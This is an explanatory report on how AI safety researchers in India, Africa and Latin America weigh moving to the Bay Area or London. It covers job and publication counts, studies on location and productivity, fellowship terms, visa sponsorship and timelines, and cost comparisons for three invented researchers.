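# Brain drain, visas and remote work for AI safety researchers outside the Bay Area and London

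## Where AI safety research is done and who is far from it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. In technical work, researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to train them to behave reliably, and study what goes on inside them (interpretability). Other research is on policy. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams, as do nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do without human help. A few governments run institutes that test models, and universities have research groups. The field was tiny until recently. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of papers at leading machine-learning and AI ethics conferences, found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4%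 of all accepted papers.

Many of the best-known AI safety employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. So are many of the fellowships through which newcomers tend to enter the field. These are paid research placements with a mentor, usually lasting three to six months. A hub is a city region with many such employers, fellowships and researchers. Many people who want to do this work live far from either hub, in India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere, so they have to consider career and country together. They can either move, which requires a programme that will take them and a visa that fits it, or find something worth doing from home. The people who run local AI safety groups worry that their best members keep leaving.

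### Counting employers, jobs and papers

No full public count of the field by city seems to exist. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes how a contractor for MATS, a large fellowship programme, tried in spring 2026 to list every organisation in the field with its staff and spending, for a report that MATS planned to publish later in the year. This was difficult because the same person can be listed as staff at four organisations, contractors are not listed at any, and many organisations do safety work with only a fraction of their staff. Directories are also hard to compile. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, but its entry for one French company notes that the company's safety mission is unconfirmed and that it was included only because a user asked for it.

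*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI safety and security postings, up to March 2026, from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. AI companies posted 645 of them (253 by Anthropic), nonprofits 440, public institutions 386 and universities 229. The rest came mostly from employers that Zurek did not try to classify, many of them small companies. The UK AI Security Institute in London posted 215 of the public-sector jobs. The count misses jobs that organisations fill without advertising, and Zurek expects senior posts to be badly underrepresented. It probably also misses employers who advertise in Chinese or Portuguese.

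Zurek did not break the jobs down by city. The best recent evidence on location is *Jobs*, the board of the directory site AISafety.com, which gives a location for each post. Between 23 February and 6 March 2026, it listed seven openings at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, all in the Bay Area. All three OpenAI jobs and the one METR job were also there, and each of Anthropic's four listed the Bay Area as a possible location. Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI were hiring in London. The board also listed AI jobs in Washington, Boston, Montreal, Paris, Zurich and several German university towns, but none in India, Africa or Latin America. Its listings in poorer countries were for other kinds of charity work, with two consultancies on lead exposure, in Vietnam and Pakistan, and a procurement internship in Malawi. Two weeks is a small sample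 and the board mixes causes, so these listings give only a rough picture of where the jobs are.

A much larger sample covers AI jobs in general, most of which have nothing to do with safety. In *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's snapshot of 27 April 2026, 48% of the 4,931 roles with a classified location were in the Bay Area, 10% in New York and 5.6% in London. The regional totals (United States, Europe, Canada, Asia-Pacific and remote) account for all the classified roles, leaving none for Africa or Latin America. Another 1,519 roles had locations too rare to classify, and a few of those may well be in Lagos or São Paulo.

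Published research is far less concentrated than jobs. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits an article to a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Share of highly cited articles | Citations per article |
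|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 5% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 6% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 2% | 13.0 |

India's output grew almost sixteenfold and nearly equals Britain's, although other researchers cite it much less. Some of that gap must exist because recent articles have had less time to collect citations. Brazil and Nigeria are not among the ten leading countries. The data use a broad definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier post on the same project's data, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the themes it covers, while a Berkeley nonprofit hiring for "AI safety" would usually mean something narrower. Even so, the contrast with the job boards is too large for definitions alone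 to explain. India has many researchers who publish on related subjects but very few employers who will pay for a career in the kind of safety research that the hubs do.

### How the Bay Area and London became hubs

*The SF Bay Area* (Ruby, 2020), a community-edited history, dates the region's head start in AI safety to February 2005, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved there. The institute, which then had another name, was one of the first organisations to work on the problem. It said at the time that it was moving to be in better contact with donors and to find staff and collaborators. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, finished moving to the Bay Area from New York in February 2013. This mattered to the field because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which became the largest funder of AI safety, grew out of GiveWell.

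Once a few organisations were in the Bay Area, more people moved there. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops in the region on clear thinking, reported in 2017 that moving there because of a workshop was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's "expected impact". This is weak evidence that the move itself caused the increase, because the center was evaluating its own workshops and people willing to change city for a cause were presumably keen already. It does show what the community considered success. 80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move to the Bay Area from Britain, didn't have visas for the whole team until April 2017, and went back in 2019.

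Safety research also settled in the Bay Area because the AI industry was already there, along with Stanford and Berkeley, and safety researchers want to be near the people who build the systems. The industry is still there. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* lists 122 of the 500 highest-valued AI companies in San Francisco, Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara combined, compared with 19 in London.

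London owes its position first to DeepMind, which started there in 2010 and which Google later bought, and then to the British government. In 2023 the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the country's AI safety institute, according to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* (it has since been renamed the AI Security Institute). By May 2025 Semafor's *Reports* (2025) described the city as "becoming the epicenter for AI safety". Constantin's *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding there and taking record amounts of office space, to the discomfort of local startups competing with them. Both hubs grew up around one or more large AI developers, which a group of volunteers in another city can't easily replicate.

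### The usual route into the field

Most newcomers take an introductory course, then do a part-time project, then a fellowship, and then look for a job. The course and the project can both be done without moving to a hub. BlueDot Impact, the best-known course provider, teaches online, and local groups also run its material in person. Programmes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp match volunteers with a mentor for several months of part-time online work, and Apart Research runs weekend hackathons that people join from anywhere. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher, reports that members of the AI safety group in Buenos Aires have produced papers on several of the field's central technical questions, largely through hackathons and conference workshops.

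Location first becomes an obstacle at the fellowship stage. Most well-known fellowships expect fellows to spend the programme in Berkeley or London, though their rules for applicants from abroad vary considerably. Competition is a greater obstacle than formal qualifications. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a list of programmes open to outsiders, notes that most of them require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Garg had spent some months applying for research posts in the field, mostly without success, before comparing the projects on offer at four programmes in December 2026 in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

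Getting a job is the other step that normally requires being in a hub, and it is hard without a fellowship or something equivalent. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who repeatedly complained of a shortage of senior researchers with time to supervise juniors, which makes organisations extremely selective in hiring. Employers who cannot supervise want people who have already worked under supervision, and a fellowship is the obvious place to get that experience. Exclusion from fellowships therefore probably sets a person back by more than the few months of research they miss.

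Experienced specialists can sometimes skip the middle steps of the route. In the postings that Zurek analysed, AI companies wanted information security skills more often (314 jobs) than research skills (239). A few employers also hire regardless of location. In late February 2026, *Jobs* listed a remote researcher position, open to applicants worldwide, at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

### Three invented researchers

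Kavya is 26 and works as a machine-learning engineer at a software company in Bengaluru. She has a computer science degree, has taken an online course and done one part-time interpretability project, and has no publications. She could have a good career if she stayed, but it would quite likely be in something other than AI safety. Semafor reported that India, which exported technical talent for decades, is gradually becoming a consumer of it as its own industry grows and emigration to the United States gets harder.

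Emeka, who is 33, runs security for a payments company in Lagos. He has never applied for a fellowship and may not need one, given what the AI companies are looking for. He has a wife and a small daughter, so any move would require papers for three people. None of the counts above includes a figure for Nigeria.

Larissa is 24 and finishing a master's degree in São Paulo on how the safeguards of language models fail in Portuguese. Brazil is a reasonable place to study that. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás built MiJaBench, an English and Portuguese test, and found that how often a model refuses harmful requests can vary sharply with the minority group they target. But *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical alignment research (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Condor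 Camp, a Brazilian-founded programme that might have been her next step, has closed. What remains of the training pipeline mostly "feeds people outward", according to the same survey. Larissa is thinking about leaving, and the AI safety group she runs at her university loses people too.

### Visas, work authorisation and sponsorship

A visa is permission to travel to a country and ask to enter it for a stated purpose. Work authorisation is the legal right to work there. People confuse the two because a work visa grants both, but a tourist visa gives no right to take a job, and a visa that admits someone as a family member may or may not let them work. A person can also have the right to work without a visa. For example, a Brazilian who also has Portuguese citizenship can take a job in Paris, because citizens of one EU country have the right to work in the others.

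Visa sponsorship is an organisation's formal support for a foreigner's visa. The organisation typically files documents, vouches for the position and pays some of the fees. Many visas require sponsorship, so the phrase "international applicants welcome" is ambiguous. It may mean that the organisation sponsors visas, or only that it will consider foreigners who already have work authorisation. In the second case, Kavya cannot use an offer from a Bay Area nonprofit unless she finds another legal basis for being there. Travel bans and special fees also affect applicants of some nationalities.

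### Brain drain and brain gain

Brain drain is the loss to a place when its skilled people leave, compared with what would have happened if they had been unable to leave. If Kavya could not emigrate, she might well stay at the software company, so Bengaluru may lose an engineer but not a safety researcher when she leaves. Larissa's departure could leave São Paulo without its student group. Brain gain is a benefit to a place from emigration. It can come from people who train in the hope of leaving, from those who return, or from the money and contacts of those who stay abroad.

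Many writers use both terms more loosely, to mean the number of people arriving minus the number leaving. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, uses them this way. It covers AI researchers in general, tracing people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from the country of their first degree to the country where they now work. On that measure, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. Yet the share of these researchers working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%. China overtook the United States despite its net loss because it was training so many more researchers and a growing proportion of them stayed.

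## Deciding whether to move: what the hubs offer and what a move costs

For Kavya and Larissa, the main attraction of the hubs is jobs, many of which require some work in person. Anthropic expects all its staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in one of its offices, and more in some roles. The pay can be very high. An old advertisement for someone to run the fellows programme at Anthropic in San Francisco gave a range of $210,000 to $425,000 a year, though that is a management post and a junior researcher at a nonprofit probably earns far less.

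### Fellowships that turn into jobs

Some fellowships double as long job interviews. Fellows at Anthropic spend four months on a project proposed by one of the company's researchers, with about $15,000 a month for computing. The company doesn't guarantee anyone a job, but tells applicants that a strong performance may show they would fit in there. In its call for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer.

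The figures from autumn 2026 are lower. Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows had joined the company full-time. The programme may not have got worse, since some people turn down offers and recent fellows had had less time to publish. If the 35% holds for all 200, Anthropic hired about 70 fellows in under two years. That is a lot compared with the 253 safety and security jobs it advertised in the three years of postings Zurek analysed.

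The 35% figure isn't a reliable estimate of Kavya's own chance of a job, though, because it applies to people Anthropic had already picked. Some of them would have found safety jobs without the fellowship, and Anthropic doesn't compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out, which would show how much the fellowship helped. A fellowship without a large employer behind it may also lead to fewer jobs.

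Supervision is probably the most valuable thing a fellow gets, given how many hiring managers complained to MATS that senior researchers have no time for juniors. Much of it can happen over video calls, but chance meetings are harder to have at a distance. Someone who works in a shared office in Berkeley may hear about a vacancy over lunch before the employer advertises it. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody records it.

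### What AI researchers want from a move

Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked AI researchers in general where they might move and why (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). In September and October 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. Among those living outside the United States, 58% put their chance of moving there within three years above 25%. The figure was 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France.

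Respondents could choose more than one reason. Professional opportunities came first (91%), followed by lifestyle and culture (79%), the political climate (66%) and having friends, family or other personal relations in the country (60%). Ease of immigration came lower, at 47%. But 69% of respondents living in the United States and 44% of those in Britain, the two hub countries, called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research, compared with between 10% and 18% in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

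Family can also be a reason to leave a hub. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities. Those who left the country mentioned family and friends abroad (57%) about as often as job opportunities abroad (58%).

These answers come from people who had already succeeded. At least 209 of the 524 lived in the United States and only 21 in China, and the regional breakdown of reasons covers Asia, Europe and North America but not Africa or Latin America. The survey also predates the pandemic and the boom in AI hiring. By Carnegie's count, the share of NeurIPS authors working in the United States fell by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, so the ranking of destinations may well have changed since the survey, though the reasons for moving have probably changed less.

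### Whether the place itself makes people more productive

Researchers in hubs may produce more only because productive people move there. Finding out whether the place itself helps requires studying people whose location had little to do with their ability.

In *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (2012), Kahn and MacGarvie, two economists at Boston University, used a visa rule to find such people. Foreign students on Fulbright scholarships, which the US government largely funds, enter the country on a J-1 exchange visitor visa. After their studies, they have to spend two years at home before they can come back to work. Kahn and MacGarvie traced 244 Fulbright scholars who earned American doctorates in science or engineering, mostly in the 1990s. They matched each scholar with another foreign student who was free to stay, from the same department and roughly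 the same year, and if possible with the same advisor. Then they counted everyone's papers up to 2007.

The rule did send people home. After their doctorates, the Fulbright scholars spent 64% of their time in their home countries, while the others spent 28%. Averaged over all countries, the Fulbright scholars published about 22% fewer papers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The picture changed when Kahn and MacGarvie let the effect vary with the income of the home country:

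| Income per head of home country | All papers | Papers as first author | Papers as last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile (poor) | −50% | −50% | −82% |
| 50th percentile | −34% | −28% | −59% |
| 75th percentile | −17% (not significant) | −2% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) |
| 90th percentile (rich) | −5% (not significant) | +17% (not significant) | +21% (not significant) |

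In science, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last author usually runs the laboratory and raises the money. Scientists who had to go back to poor countries were therefore set back most in becoming leaders of their own groups.

The table gives the effect of the rule, which is smaller than the effect of living abroad because some Fulbright scholars stayed in the United States anyway and some of the other scientists went home. To estimate the effect of location itself, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016), in *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, used visa status to predict where each scientist would live and compared output across the predicted locations. This kept scientists' own choice of country from distorting the result. They found a large loss for poor countries and none for rich ones. In an early draft of the paper, Kahn and MacGarvie (2008), scientists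 published 57% fewer papers in a country of median income and 8% fewer in a rich one, though the second difference was not significant. The final numbers may differ.

How far to trust this result depends on whether the two groups were equally good to begin with. The best foreign students may get unconditional funding from their university and so never apply for a Fulbright, but Fulbright committees choose on merit. Kahn and MacGarvie expected the loss to shrink when they used visa status in this way, but it grew from 30% to 54% on average. They found this perplexing and warned that their method might exaggerate the harm of living abroad. A real loss in poor countries still seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

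Of the 244 Fulbright scholars, 93 came from Mexico and none came from India, Brazil or Nigeria. Everyone in the study already had an American doctorate, so it measures what happens when a trained scientist leaves. Kavya has never had a research supervisor, and she wants to know what the training is worth.

In some ways, working in a poor country should hurt a researcher less in AI safety than in biology or engineering. A lot of safety research needs only rented computing and access to a model, which Kavya can get in Bengaluru, whereas a biologist who goes home may find no laboratory. But the scientists who went home presumably also suffered from a shortage of research jobs, and in AI safety that shortage is severe outside the hubs. The penalty is probably large for someone who needs a local employer and smaller for someone with a grant or a remote job. The study is fairly reassuring for a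 researcher in Toronto or Melbourne, with one main exception: in the 2008 draft, living abroad, even in a rich country, cut the share of papers with an American co-author by about 26 percentage points. That could hurt in a field where co-authors often do the hiring.

A second well-known study, by the economist Enrico Moretti (2021), compared places within the United States, using American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to test whether inventors patent more in larger technology clusters. On average, an inventor in a cluster 10% larger had about 0.65% more patents. At that rate, an inventor in a cluster ten times the size would have about 17% more.

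To show that the clusters caused the extra patents, Moretti followed inventors who changed city. If they patented more after moving to a larger cluster, and their patenting had not already been rising, the cluster probably helped. But Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, showed that Moretti's calculation did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe included that change, the effect disappeared.

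Moretti's second test used the growth of a field in other cities to predict the growth of each cluster. This was meant to rule out hidden causes, such as a local subsidy that attracts inventors and also pays for patents. But the data were in the wrong order, so the computer calculated differences between cities instead of changes within each one. With the error corrected, that result was no longer significant either.

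The *American Economic Review*, which had published Moretti's paper, accepted Wiebe's comment on it. The comment leaves a correlation that may or may not be causal. Wiebe notes that the data misclassify some moves, which could hide a real effect. In the blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe adds that patents from larger clusters seem to be of lower quality, judging by citations, and advises readers not to change their minds much because of Moretti's paper. Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's study because it was the main evidence on technology clusters behind the funder's housing policy grants.

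Kavya could have learned little from Moretti's study even if it had held up. Safety researchers rarely file patents, and a gain of 17% is small compared with the difference between doing safety research and not doing it. Evidence on whether colleagues make researchers more productive is also mixed. *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2013) cites Waldinger's finding that German scientists were no less productive after their Jewish colleagues lost their posts under the Nazis, although the affected universities suffered in the long run. Jobs and supervision are better reasons to move to a hub than the general benefits of being near clever people.

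### The argument over expensive cities

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and much of AI safety's early money and staff came from it. Its members often urge one another to move to the Bay Area. One member, who lives in Sheffield in the north of England, thinks people who can work from anywhere should ask whether they spend too much on housing. This member bought a one-bedroom flat for £70,000 and reckons that housing in London costs three to six times as much. Low costs let people take risks, such as starting an organisation, or hold out longer for the right job. The member's friends in hubs mostly work from home and go to at most two events a month. The member thinks most people overrate living in a hub, especially after the first one to three months.

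Others disagree, often from experience. Someone who returned to Melbourne after more than four years in Oxford and London suspects they achieve much less now, despite attending one or two conferences a year. Fewer employers will hire across that many time zones, and conversations at conferences don't replace informal ones at work. Another objection is that two events a month add up to a lot over a year. A third is that moving somewhere cheaper can't save you more than you already spend, while the right city might multiply your earnings or impact by ten. Several people doubt that many jobs can be done from anywhere.

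Accounts of the costs also differ. One person spending a few months in San Francisco pays only about $1,100 a month more than in a cheaper part of Europe, and over half of the extra goes on membership of a shared office. But they sleep in a very cheap shared flat and live partly on beans, which someone with children could not do for long. Another person moved to Paraguay, saved 80–90% of their earnings and used the money to start a project, but admits that living in the United States might have done more good if it had brought in more funding.

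All of this evidence is anecdotal, and most of it comes from people who can travel fairly freely. Sheffield is two hours from London by train, but Kavya would need a visa for every conference, so living cheaply at home and visiting often is much harder for her than for someone with a British passport.

Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Sheffield resident accepts that a hub can be worth the money for people early in their careers, for teams that already share an office and for some people in AI safety who need to hear news quickly. If the first few months bring most of the benefit, a short funded stay is well worth pursuing for a newcomer. The case for paying Bay Area rent for years to work alone on a laptop is much weaker.

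### Three options for Kavya

Suppose Kavya compares staying in Bengaluru, spending 12 weeks in Berkeley on a funded fellowship, and moving to the Bay Area for a permanent job. The figures in this table are all assumptions or calculated from assumptions, and she should replace them with her own. The 12 weeks count as three months.

| | Stay | Visit for 12 weeks, then return | Move with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
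| Monthly income after tax | $2,000 | $5,000 during the visit, then $2,000 | $8,500 |
| Monthly rent | $400 | $2,000 in Berkeley, plus $400 to keep her flat | $2,500 |
| Other monthly costs | $500 | $1,500 in Berkeley, then $500 | $2,500 |
| Travel, visa and moving costs | None | $2,000 | $8,000, plus $2,000 a year for trips home |
| Months without pay | None | Two, after returning | None |
| Savings after two years | $26,400 | $20,400 | $72,000 |
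| Chance of a hub job within two years | 3% | 15% | Has one already |

The permanent move wins easily on money, but Kavya can't simply choose it. She needs an employer that will hire her and sponsor a visa, so for now her real choice is between staying and applying for fellowships. (Anthropic's pays far more than the table assumes, at $3,850 a week, but she would already need work authorisation in the United States, Britain or Canada.)

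The visit costs her $6,000 compared with staying: $4,000 in lost pay and $2,000 in travel and visa costs. It raises her chance of a hub job by 12 percentage points. Three years in a hub job would leave her about $72,000 better off than three years in Bengaluru, so the visit would pay for itself if it raised her chance by about 8 points. If the job lasted only a year, the gain would be about $19,000 and she would need 32 points. Visa trouble that cut the job short could therefore make the visit not worth the money. She should also ask her employer for unpaid leave. If she could return to work immediately, the visit would cost her only $2,000, and 11 points would be enough even for a job that lasted a year.

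The income in the last column corresponds to a salary of roughly $150,000 before tax. If a nonprofit paid her $6,000 a month after tax, she would save slightly less than in Bengaluru, and the work would be the only reason to move, though it may be reason enough. If staying means remaining at the software company, she will do hardly any safety research. If she can get a grant or a remote research job, staying looks much better.

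Suppose her parents live in Bengaluru and are getting old. Once she has paid for the move, the hub job lets her save about $2,200 a month more than she could at home, even after paying for trips back. She can ask herself whether she would give up that much to see her parents every week. Much of the appeal of a 12-week visit is that she hardly has to make this choice.

For Emeka the visit is the worst option. He would have to either spend three months away from his small daughter or get papers for three people for a short stay, and AI companies might hire him for his security skills without a visit. If he moved for good, a lot would depend on whether his wife could work. If she couldn't, and he took home $12,000 a month while the family spent $10,000 on rent, childcare and everything else, they would save $2,000 a month, less whatever she had been earning in Lagos.

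Larissa has the least to lose from a visit, because she is finishing her degree and has no salary to give up. A fellowship that covered her expenses would cost her almost nothing, but she would have to find someone to run the student group while she was away.

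## Finding a fellowship that accepts people from abroad

For her 12-week visit, Kavya needs a programme that will take her and that she can legally attend. Most well-known programmes accept applications from anywhere. Fewer will help her get into the country, and none clearly promises that she could work from Bengaluru.

In Berkeley, the main options are MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and Astra. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the terms for its January 2027 cohort. OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship as a pilot in April. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, runs Astra, and its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* covers the technical research branch.

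Britain has more programmes, though they mostly pay less. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is for people who want to work on AI governance and policy. LASR Labs puts fellows in teams of three or four to write a technical paper. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ten weeks of research in Cambridge, and *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) advertises nine weeks in London with an outside mentor. ARENA is a training course in machine-learning engineering that pays nothing, but its former students have gone on to several of the other programmes.

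| Programme and cohort | Place | Length | Pay | Visa sponsorship | Remote participation | Where fellows may work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, January 2027 | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $1,600 a week, plus housing and travel | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | Case by case | No fixed list of countries |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | Berkeley or London | 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | None | Yes | US, UK or Canada |
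| OpenAI, September 2026 | Berkeley | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, no amount announced | Not announced | Yes | Not announced |
| Astra, September 2026 | Berkeley, or London for people already in the UK | September to February | $8,400 a month | J-1, and some student visas | Rarely | No fixed list of countries |
| GovAI, January 2027 | London | 12 weeks | £12,000, plus help with travel | Three-month work visa | Not normally | UK |
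| LASR Labs, January 2027 | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food and flights | Exchange visa | No | UK |
| ERA, January 2027 | Cambridge | 10 weeks | £10,000, plus travel | Yes | In some cases | No fixed list of countries |
| Pivotal, June 2026 | London | 9 weeks | £6,000 or £8,000, plus travel and up to £2,000 for housing | Fellows arrange their own | No | UK |
| ARENA, October 2026 | London | 4–5 weeks | None, but housing, food and travel are free | Pays visa costs only | No | UK |

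Applications for all these cohorts have closed. The table is a guide to what the next round will probably look like, but the terms may well change.

Anthropic pays the most by far. The British programmes range from about £670 a week for an ordinary Pivotal fellow to about £1,150 at LASR Labs. Housing matters almost as much as the stipend. Astra pays $8,400 a month and MATS pays $6,900 or so, but MATS also houses its fellows. At the $2,000 rent assumed for Kavya earlier, that makes MATS the slightly better deal. Free housing would save her $6,000 over the 12 weeks, which is the whole cost of the visit, apart from flights, in her comparison with staying at home. MATS also covers the flights. She may owe tax on the stipend, depending on her tax residence.

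### How to read a listing

"Open to all nationalities", "remote" and "visa support" are three separate promises, and a programme can make any one of them without the others.

Openness to all nationalities is the weakest assurance, because it means only that nobody will reject Kavya's application because of her passport. MATS accepts applications from citizens of any country, and Pivotal from anyone over 18 who is serious about the work. Anthropic doesn't exclude any nationality either, but its fellows need work authorisation, which Kavya lacks, and during the programme they must be in the country that granted it. An Indian citizen with the right to work in Toronto could apply. Anthropic kept the same rule in a later call.

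The rule applies only to the fellowship. Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff, though not for every role or candidate, and retains an immigration lawyer to help. So the company might bring Kavya to San Francisco for a permanent job, but it won't bring her for the four-month fellowship that could show she deserves one. Its only stated reason is that it can't sponsor fellows at present. GovAI manages to arrange visas for three-month placements, though they are a lot of trouble for such a short stay.

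"Remote" often means remote within certain countries. Anthropic's remote fellows, for example, can live in the UK or Canada. OpenAI also lets fellows work remotely, but its announcement doesn't list eligible countries, so applicants should check the application form before starting a research proposal. Part-time programmes such as SPAR avoid the problem because they are online from the start.

"Visa support" covers everything from sponsorship to a helpful letter. GovAI, ERA and LASR Labs all offer help with an actual visa. ARENA pays what it costs to get one but doesn't offer to sponsor it. Pivotal Research's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) tells fellows to come to Britain as visitors, under a provision for academics, and makes getting the documents their sole responsibility. Pivotal supplies a letter of invitation and some money. (The guide dates from May 2024, and Pivotal may have changed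 its approach since.)

LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, runs a winter fellowship and seeks visa sponsorship through a partner organisation for fellows who meet the visa conditions. The partner assesses each case, and the British Home Office makes the final decision. Other programmes are less explicit about visas, but no programme can guarantee one, because governments issue them.

Some listings also contradict themselves. ERA says on its home page that it covers lodging, but in its answers to applicants it says that it doesn't provide accommodation and that they should pay for it from the stipend. In Cambridge, the difference could easily be a few thousand pounds. MATS gives December as the start of an extension to a programme that ends in April. Pivotal's visa guide recommends a hotel booking as proof of accommodation, then a page later lists hotel bookings among the documents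 to avoid.

Reposted listings are less reliable. Scholars World, a site that collects scholarships, advertised OpenAI's fellowship with visa support and $3,850 a week. Neither detail is in OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic pays its fellows the same amount, so someone may have mixed up the two programs, or the figure may come from the application form.

Applicants can also confuse fellowships because several share a building. Constellation hosts Anthropic and OpenAI fellows in Berkeley alongside its own, and it handles recruitment for Anthropic. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists mentors from both companies, using an asterisk to mark those who take part through their own employer's programme. Kavya might read that Astra supports J-1 visas, pick a mentor from Anthropic, and unknowingly apply to a fellowship that doesn't sponsor visas.

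Kavya could clear up most of this with one email. She could explain that she is an Indian citizen living in India, with no right to work in the United States or Britain, and ask which visa the programme would sponsor, who issues the paperwork, and whether she could start from home if it came late. A programme that has brought in fellows from India should be able to answer quickly.

### Why programmes want fellows on site

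MATS encourages people to come in person because much of the benefit comes from daily contact with other fellows and people in the field. Whether someone can take part remotely depends mainly on the mentor, and many are open to it, especially for people with family obligations. ERA says it wants a cohesive cohort, so its answer to requests for remote work is "most likely no", with some exceptions. ARENA expects its students to find research collaborators in the shared London office where it teaches. GovAI makes some accommodations for exceptional senior candidates but doesn't say whether these include working from abroad.

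These reasons have little to do with supervision. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages, and ERA mentors give feedback in a weekly call, even to fellows in Cambridge. Chance meetings are harder to replace remotely. Constellation reports more than 300 visits a week from experts in the field.

Visa rules can also restrict part-time work. MATS lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week, but those who need a J-1 visa can do so only from Britain or remotely.

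### Ten weeks to get a visa

Applications for the January 2027 MATS cohort closed on 6 September 2026. MATS planned to send offers in early to mid-November, for a start on 19 January. An offer on 10 November would give Kavya ten weeks to get a J-1 visa. She would need documents from a sponsor and then, normally, an interview at an American consulate.

If the documents take three weeks, she can attend an interview from 1 December. If the consulate then needs ten days to return her passport with the visa, and she wants to land three days before the programme starts, the interview has to take place by 6 January. She can therefore wait five weeks for an appointment, but not six. If the documents took five weeks, she could wait at most three weeks, and that period would include Christmas and New Year, when consulates close for several days.

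Larissa has to make the same calculation in São Paulo, where the wait for a visa appointment is different. Waits vary between consulates in the same country and from month to month, so neither of them can use a national figure for India or Brazil to judge whether five weeks is enough. The US State Department publishes estimates for each consulate. Both should check the estimate for students and exchange visitors, because the wait for tourists can be very different, and they should do so when they apply in September and again when an offer comes.

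MATS sometimes lets people with urgent prior commitments arrive late, and might do the same for someone whose visa is delayed. It pays in proportion to time spent, so missing two weeks would cost Kavya $3,200. MATS also says it can probably accommodate people with American visa trouble in its London office. But it offers no visa support for London, so this mainly helps people who can already enter Britain and do research there. The better fallback for Kavya is to start remotely and fly out when her visa arrives. She would need her mentor's agreement, and should ask for it before November.

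Other programmes leave anywhere from five weeks to nearly four months:

| Programme | Decisions | Start | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | October 2026 | 18 January 2027 | 11–16 |
| MATS | Early to mid-November 2026 | 19 January 2027 | 9–11 |
| LASR Labs | November 2026 | 11 January 2027 | 6–10 |
| Astra, previous cohort | 6 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 | Just under 9 |
| OpenAI | By 25 July 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 7 |
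| Pivotal | By 22 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 5 |

GovAI's schedule leaves the most time to get a visa, but people who need one have to apply in July for a job that starts in January. GovAI also warns that they will have to stay in the country where they apply for the visa for some time while it is processed. This would conflict with plans to attend a conference abroad in December.

Five weeks is plenty of time for a Pivotal fellow who can visit Britain without a visa, but very tight for Kavya, who needs one. She would have to show that she intends to go home. Pivotal Research suggests evidence such as a return ticket and a letter from an employer granting leave, so taking unpaid leave would help with the visa as well as save her money. The guide covers only stays of up to six months. Strong projects can get up to six months of extra funding after the nine weeks, and Häberli and colleagues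 report that about 90% of applications for extensions succeeded in the previous cohort. The nine weeks and a full extension together last longer than a six-month visit, so a fellow visiting Britain couldn't spend the whole extension in London.

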